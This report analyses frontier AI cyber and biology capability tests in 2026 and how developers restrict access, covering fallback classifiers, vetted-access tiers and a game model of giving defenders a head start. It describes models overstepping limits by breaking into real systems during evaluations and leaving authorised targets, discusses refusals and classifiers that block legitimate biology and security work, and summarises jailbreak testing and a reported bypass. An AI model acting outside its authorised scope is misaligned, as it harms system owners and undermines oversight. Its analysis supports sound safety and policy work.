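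The AI Security Institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Its designers expected it to remain difficult for some time. They gave it stronger security controls and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it.

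| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small company network with weak defences | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
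| Zero Energy, a company network with stronger defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's summary of the findings, a typical successful run used about $168 of computing with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the Institute had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

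Zero Energy only partly answers the question the Institute left open in April. It had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Thesis9 notes that the Institute plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside. The Institute had also switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without the restrictions an ordinary customer would face.

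OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published in November, rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical. The Institute considers its own results consistent with that rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

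Tests on real products show a less complete success. The security company Irregular gave models real software and hardware and asked them to find unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

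GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's success rate on Irregular's hardest challenges but still failed most of them. It did better on prepared exercises, solving 20 of Irregular's 22 narrower tasks at least once and, according to SecurityWeek, achieving a perfect score on ExploitBench. ExploitBench, which had separated Mythos Preview from every other model in May, was therefore of little use for measuring the best models by September.

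### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the alarm over Mythos Preview. Other sceptics objected that outsiders could not check software flaws whose details Anthropic had not disclosed, and that smaller or publicly available models might find the same ones. Some critics suspected a marketing campaign, but Anthropic could have had a commercial motive and still have been right about the model.

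The objection about secrecy was reasonable in April. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, since publishing them would have helped attackers, but readers then had to trust its count. Others have since supplied better evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped to find. Its engineers know the code and had no reason to repair problems that did not exist. The Institute's tests and ExploitBench do not depend on undisclosed flaws.

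Mozilla's fixes are also the clearest evidence that this dangerous skill is useful for defense. An attacker might have used some of the flaws, and none will work against an updated copy of Firefox. But the number of fixes, 271, doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, because many of the flaws are hard to exploit and criminals might never have found the rest.

The claim that other models could do the same work has held up better. By the end of April, the AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was already on general sale (Willison, 2026). Less capable models are useful too. When the Institute used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, every one found something worth fixing, and the Institute expects any recent language model to help defenders in this way.

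This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique much more than the claim that it was dangerous. On ExploitBench, older models could trigger the flaws, so a sceptic who gave one of them the right piece of code could reasonably expect it to recognise the problem. But they could not turn those flaws into full control, which Mythos Preview did about half the time. If several companies soon reach the same level, the hazard becomes harder to contain. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the Institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, other developers would reach it whether or not they wanted to.

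In July, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by less than they had in 2025, but said that this did not predict whether they would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, did match them. The Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected users in June and described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

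In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Kimi's release came at the early end of that range. Anyone who downloads Kimi's weights can remove its safeguards, so tests of models at this level with safeguards switched off now measure capabilities that the public can use.

A more lasting objection is that success in a test may not carry over to real systems. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of using frontier models for cyber defence, warns of the same models the Institute had tested that a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to useful work. Real networks contain old equipment, undocumented changes and people who notice when something breaks, all of which can hinder an attacker. But forgotten accounts and unpatched software can also make a real network easier to enter than a carefully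 built test range.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

For much of 2026, models became more capable without a visible matching rise in real attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. By the start of November, the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

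Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers were adapting software that security professionals use to test their clients' defences, and connecting it to cheap open models or to commercial models reached through illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

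These attacks looked quite different from the ones in the tests. The NCSC saw attackers exploit only known weaknesses, and it judged that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools gave attackers no technique that a typical criminal lacked, but they searched faster and more thoroughly than people do, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. In the formula for expected harm, AI had so far mainly increased the number of attempts and the chance that one would find a neglected weakness.

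The observed harm therefore only weakly supports withholding Mythos Preview. Attackers have not needed a model that can write new browser exploits, because many organisations still leave passwords exposed or fail to install updates. Restricting a developer's best model also does not stop attackers who use cheap open models.

The lack of known attacks with the strongest models is weak evidence that those models are safe to release, because developers had restricted them and few criminals could use them freely. Skilful attacks are also less likely to be detected than clumsy ones. The NCSC noted that current tools are easy to detect because they create so much suspicious activity, and warned that future ones might be quieter. Kimi K3.1 Pro may provide a better test because its weights are public, but they were released only in November, after the attacks that the NCSC described had begun.

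Some models have also broken into real systems without a criminal directing them. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all did so while their developers or others were evaluating their security skills. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show that a model can cause trouble outside a test even when its users mean no harm, and without using its most advanced skills.

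### What the biology tests measured

Biology tests are further removed than cyber tests from the harm they are meant to predict. A tester can run an exploit on a copy of a browser to see whether it works, but nobody can responsibly build a biological weapon to find out whether a model's advice would work. Researchers instead test related scientific skills or ask experts to grade written plans.

Models' scientific skills have improved quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could match or outperform skilled specialists at designing proteins for drugs, using standard design software and no human help. The model chose where on its target a protein should bind, ran the software and recovered from errors. Nine of 14 targets yielded strong candidates, which Anthropic was still investigating. Anthropic's experts estimated that the model made parts of the work about ten times faster.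 In blind comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of earlier Claude models about 80% of the time.

Anthropic's own staff made most of these judgements, and a promising candidate is still a long way from a drug. However, a separate laboratory working on the same problem corroborated one of the hypotheses, about a protein in *E. coli*.

The same announcement used a test involving viruses to show how such skills could be misused. Gene therapy companies use adeno-associated viruses to carry genetic material into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect whether the virus's outer shell assembled correctly. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished variants, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic had not trained its models specifically for this task,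 yet the Mythos models outperformed AI systems built for work on proteins.

Anthropic argued that the ability that helps a company design a better gene therapy could help someone else design a dangerous virus. The result supports that argument only in part. Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it correctly does not give anyone a way to make a virus spread between people or cause disease. The models also only made predictions and did not produce anything. The result is good evidence that a general-purpose model can acquire a useful biological skill without specific training, but very weak evidence that the model could guide someone to a usable weapon.

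Anthropic had examined weapons more directly in April, using versions of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. It first asked more than a dozen specialists to explore with the model how someone might cause a catastrophe, and to rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model gave specific, useful information and saved an expert time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists valued how quickly it summarised research across several fields, but found that it was overconfident, tended to suggest needlessly complicated plans and seldom challenged mistaken assumptions. Several independently concluded that the model helped most on subjects the user knew least about, although one cautioned that users might get this impression partly because they struggle to spot errors outside their own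 field.

A second study measured uplift with comparison groups. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number of procedures | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
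| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But none of them produced a complete procedure, and even the best had two critical failures, while Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The groups were small and did not all work under the same conditions, which may be why the older Opus 4.5 appears to beat Opus 4.6. The model did about as well alone as with a trained biologist, which suggests that the biologists could not correct most of its mistakes. Anthropic says that even a perfect written procedure would be difficult to carry out in a laboratory.

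In a third study, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model's help, and that the results were about the same as with earlier models. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. Mythos Preview could therefore speed up someone with the necessary expertise more easily than it could replace that expertise.

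Automated tests gave a more alarming impression. On virology questions that included images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, while human experts averaged 0.221. In another test, it designed RNA sequences and predicted how well they would work. On average it did better than three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had taken the same test, although it did not beat the best of them. Yet biologists using the model could not produce a complete procedure. They evidently lacked something other than knowledge that a quiz can measure, so a developer that relied on such scores alone would overestimate the danger.

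Anthropic concluded in April that, with its safeguards in place, the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It withheld Mythos Preview for reasons other than biology. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, and that the risk from those weapons would remain low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone.

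By June, Anthropic was no longer certain that it was enough to block only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, as it had done before. It said that well-resourced groups might seek help with highly dangerous research, and that models had become better at real scientific tasks. When it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it therefore sent most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, including questions from researchers with legitimate purposes. Anthropic did not report that Mythos 5 had helped anyone produce a workable weapon plan. But it had no safe way to test for that harm and could not rule it out, so it restricted the model's scientific help even though it could demonstrate the benefits.

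## How access to hazardous capabilities is restricted

A developer can restrict access by model, by domain or by user. When it restricts a model, only organisations it has chosen can use that model, even for harmless tasks such as translating a letter. When it restricts a domain, anyone can use the model, but the developer blocks requests in certain fields, such as writing exploits. When it restricts by user, it decides which of those fields to open based on a person's identity and job. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. By November it was selling a successor to the public with some domains blocked, and unblocking them for vetted customers.

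### From Project Glasswing to paired releases

Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing widely used software before attackers have equally good models. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The other organisations that Anthropic admitted in April could use the model to scan their own software and open-source code. Anthropic gave no one else access because it had no reliable way to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. Until those safeguards were ready, people who wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary programming or research could not use it either.

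In early June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model answered most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The weaker model also took over when Anthropic suspected distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to offer selected biologists a version of Mythos 5 with the biology safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards in place.

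Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had since built stronger ones, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

Anthropic kept the pairing in later versions, which it announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

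| Date in 2026 | Release or change | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| | Mythos 5 | Glasswing participants |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Everyone |
| | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted security and life sciences organisations, at first only in the United States |
| 6 October | Three tiers of vetted access for security work | Applicants whom Anthropic approves |
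| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone |
| | Mythos 5.2 | Approved applicants in cybersecurity or biomedical research |

### What happens to a request

When a pharmacologist asks Fable 5.2 in the Claude app for help designing a drug molecule, classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. An attached document could therefore trigger a block even if the pharmacologist did not write it.

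The classifiers cover drug design, among other fields, so they stop Fable from answering, and the app sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. The pharmacologist sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the pharmacologist changes back. Changing back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifiers again.

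Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes several variations on this sequence. Fable passes requests for exploits to an older model, Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Fable also hands over a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. It blocks attempts to extract its private reasoning without passing them to another model. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation. Companies that use Fable through the API have to set up the fallback themselves, or their software only receives a message that the model has stopped.

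When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers and people using the models through other companies' cloud services. A classifier may miss an attack split into many harmless-looking requests, but an investigator who can see all the requests together has a better chance of spotting it. Anthropic said it would not train models on the stored data, would log each time an employee looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

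At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The other sessions ran on Fable 5 throughout, with effectively the same performance as Mythos 5. Most customers would therefore rarely notice the restriction, but the rate could be much higher among the people it affects most. If biologists and security professionals accounted for 3% of all sessions, and every one of their sessions triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

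### Why classifiers block harmless requests

A classifier has to sort requests that can look identical whether the user means well or intends harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines similarly have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Someone planning harm can describe their work as ordinary research.

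Developers can make a classifier miss fewer harmful requests by letting it block more doubtful ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier with such a margin can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one in 10,000 biology requests comes from someone with harmful intent, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged half as many, it would still block about 250 harmless requests for each harmful one.

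Anthropic at first blocked Fable 5 from handling almost all biology requests. The company says it would otherwise have had to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. In August it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, produced new training examples from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to Opus fell by about 85%. The change mostly helped patients, students and clinicians with everyday questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

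SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity activities into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fable 5 blocks the first two categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware and data theft. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly carry out some prohibited activities, such as testing whether an intruder could avoid detection, but it prohibits them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

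Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its restrictions on cyber use. At the end of June, it trained a new cyber classifier to stop a reported bypass, and said it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In September, with Fable 5.1, it began letting the public use the model to find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic expected users of its coding product to see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session as a result. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to Opus.

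### How well the safeguards resist bypass

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour, but the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Before the June release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in Fable 5, and they found no universal one in over 1,000 hours of testing. One external partner also sent the model single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing. That partial success is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 1,000-hour result, since criminals who could profit from a bypass can search for far longer.

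Anthropic wants to make universal jailbreaks so slow and expensive to develop that it can notice an attempt and respond before anyone uses the technique at scale. It does not expect to prevent all of them. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and in September the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. Those statements cover only the jailbreaks Anthropic knows about, and they depend on its ability to monitor use, which is one reason it wanted to keep 30 days of traffic.

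### Vetted users and the Cyber Verification Program

Professionals whose work the classifiers block can apply to have the safeguards relaxed. For security work, they apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which until October 2026 offered one level of access to some of Anthropic's less powerful models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Existing members of Project Glasswing moved into the highest tier.

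| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

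Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individual applicants to provide a government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration number and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they must also attest that they carry out background checks, control their employees' devices and limit outgoing network connections, and must supply evidence of competence such as professional certificates or a past test report. Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier together with the US government.

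Approval covers only an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, who may not prompt the model themselves. Approval does not remove the biology safeguards. Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform lose access until it is back within the limit.

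Identity checks can establish who applied, but they don't stop a thief from stealing an honest customer's account. The programme therefore requires extra login protection and, for most approved users, access keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require a login method that resists phishing. Anthropic also monitors approved customers by default and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

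The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, is the counterpart for biologists. It relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research but keeps the other safeguards in place. It had enrolled its first participants by September, and organisations could apply by November.

### Giving users results instead of the model

Some customers can benefit from a restricted model without being able to prompt it. Since August, Claude Security, a product for business customers, has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code for flaws. The customer receives a list of findings with suggested repairs, which a person must approve before they are applied. The customer cannot ask the model to turn a finding into an exploit.

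Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because it lets an attacker try to steer the model. The company is also letting security firms build Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, that lets approved partners use its cyber models in their products and services.

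This takes Shevlane's idea of structured access further, since customers cannot write their own prompts as GPT-3 users could. It suits tasks that a company can define in advance, such as scanning and patching, but not the investigation of an unfamiliar intrusion, where new questions keep coming up. A list of flaws is also useful to an attacker who can get a copy of the code, so the arrangement is safest when customers scan only software they own.

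### OpenAI's specialised cyber models

OpenAI's programme for vetted security users began as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to security professionals who applied for it. It was the first of four cyber-specific models OpenAI released that year, by the count in Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as converging on selective access, which let them control their most capable cyber models and still sell them.

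In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general-purpose model without the external filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models in each tier completed a set of advanced requests, many of them for exploits.

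| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse them. The filters matter more for everyday defensive work, which they sometimes block even though the model would do it. OpenAI had to train a different model for researchers who write exploits. Anthropic, by contrast, describes Mythos and Fable as the same model and changes the safeguards around it. The 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber also shows that vetting did not end refusals, which researchers with access to that model had complained about.

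Like Anthropic, OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and limits what approved customers may do. It also requires them to make legal declarations about their work, and since September individual members have needed a physical security key to log in.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical. The model went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). By default, API customers must connect to it from networks that OpenAI has approved.

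Vetting customers does not control what a model does without being asked, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. According to Riley, the model went outside those targets in 0.07% of runs in a test with decoy systems, similar to the one Astra had faced, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It stayed within them in every run when given additional instructions.

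OpenAI also restricts its general-purpose models. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's cyber functions to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced ones in stages through Daybreak, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). By November it was extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. GPT-6.2 Astra also has cyber safeguards for ordinary customers. OpenAI offers its separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, through trusted access.

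### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. This is closer to the staged release of GPT-2 than to Anthropic's permanent division between Fable and Mythos, because the defenders' advantage is getting the model earlier.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, allowed for something similar in the risk framework it published in 2025. The framework says that the company could reserve the full functions of a future Grok for trusted parties and government agencies. That wording leaves xAI free to decide whether and when to do so, which is a much weaker commitment than a working programme with published conditions.

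Chinese developers now publish the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. Classifiers on a developer's website do not restrict people who download the model. Anthropic requires background checks for firms that want to use Mythos 5.2 to develop exploits, but anyone, including a criminal, can download Kimi anonymously.

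### What restrictions cost legitimate users

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, Anthropic's own test scores roughly measure how much the safeguards reduce performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable, a difference that could be chance. The public version keeps most of the model's ability on both tests. But the safeguards sometimes intervened in tasks with no obvious connection to weapons or hacking. During tests of general computer use, Fable 5.1 received a zero for every task they interrupted.

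The restrictions affect specialists much more. An unvetted molecular biologist cannot use Fable for the central part of the job, although Anthropic advertised biology as one of the model's strengths. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send such biology questions to an older model. Security professionals had the same trouble with several developers' models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

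A weaker answer is usually better than none, and in this respect Anthropic's fallback inconveniences users less than a refusal would. It can still disrupt work that depends on consistent quality, such as a long coding task during which the model changes. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests between AI models, told Axios his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

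Vetted access reduces these losses but adds delay and paperwork. In the autumn, Red Team Access reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Anthropic also warns approved users that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows.

At first, every customer lost privacy, including those who never asked about biology or hacking. Many businesses handle confidential data and had arranged for AI companies not to store it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that, once Anthropic kept all traffic and worked closely with the US government, safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become "adjacent concepts".

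Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers. Data is stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, where automated checks run on it, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic began phasing in the system in the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable without data retention until it was ready. For those customers, it temporarily went without the records it had called necessary for detecting complex attacks. Other Fable users' data is still stored for 30 days by default.

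## Whether restriction gives defenders more time than attackers

In April 2026, Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have models like Mythos Preview, and that some might not release them safely. It gave the model to defenders first so that they could repair important software before then. The argument for restricting a model on these grounds has four premises:

- Attackers would gain from a general release.
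- Restriction delays them.
- Defenders use the delay to protect themselves.
- The protection is worth more than the benefits that restriction postpones.

Tests give good evidence that attackers would gain from a model's release. Mythos Preview wrote exploits that earlier models could not, and attackers with unrestricted access could have used that skill, though most attackers in 2026 managed without it. The gain depends on the kind of release, and Fable 5, whose safeguards block requests for exploits, offers attackers far less than downloadable weights would. It is much less clear whether restriction delays attackers for long, or whether defenders can repair enough software in the meantime.

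### Vulnerability disclosure as a precedent

Security researchers already give defenders a head start when they find a flaw. By convention, they report it privately to the software's maintainers and publish the details 90 days later. If the maintainers release a patch sooner, the researchers wait about 45 days after the patch so users can install it. Anthropic follows this convention for flaws that its models find. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company expects the pace and scale of AI discovery to create new problems.

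*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) sets out when such a delay works. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, and the maintainers must patch it before anyone else rediscovers it. Users must then install the patch before attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and write an exploit. AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet. Anyone with a capable model can search the same code, and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

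Some rediscovery may already be happening. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws listed in Anthropic's public records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. The maintainers may have fixed some of the 18 by chance while making other changes, but other people had probably found at least a few.

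Vulnerability disclosure is only a partial precedent for withholding a model. A researcher who withholds the details of a flaw knows who can fix it, and the deadline for publication gives those maintainers a reason to hurry. A withheld model could find flaws in almost any software, and no particular maintainer faces a deadline. Anthropic made general release of such models depend on its own safeguards being ready, and set no target for how much software defenders should have repaired by then.

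### Why giving both sides the same model may not help defenders

Landolt and colleagues treat the release of a new AI model as a game. The developer moves first and decides how many weeks defenders get the model before attackers do. It can also release the model to both sides at once, or to neither, which leaves both with the previous model. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weeks.

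The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each side attempts one step a week and is more likely to succeed with a better model. An attacker with an exploit can cause damage every week, in proportion to the share of computers still unpatched. Users take nine weeks to install a patch once it ships, however good the defender's model is. That figure comes from an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. The attacker can also wait for the patch and work backwards from it to an exploit.

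A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues put the attacker's weekly chance of writing an exploit at 0.14 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.26 with Mythos Preview, so the average time for this step falls from about seven weeks to about four. The defender's chance of successfully testing a patch rises only from 0.29 to 0.37. If the attacker does not wait for the patch, adding up the average times for every step gives the following results for a single flaw.

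| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides move to Mythos Preview, the defender finishes three weeks sooner but the attacker finishes nearly five weeks sooner, so the attacker's lead doubles. If only the defender has the new model, the patch is ready before the exploit. Early access still does not prevent all the damage, because only about a sixth of users have installed the patch by the time the exploit is ready.

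Landolt and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved the full game. When they switched both sides from GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's total losses barely changed. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone, while the attacker had Opus 4.6, reduced those losses by 28% and lowered the attack frequency to 0.26. Withholding the new model from everyone gives up this gain because neither side gets an advantage.

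For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, when there are two flaws, the developer's best choice is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Anthropic released Fable 5 only nine weeks after Mythos Preview, but with safeguards meant to keep attackers from using its full hacking ability.

### How far to trust the 24-week result

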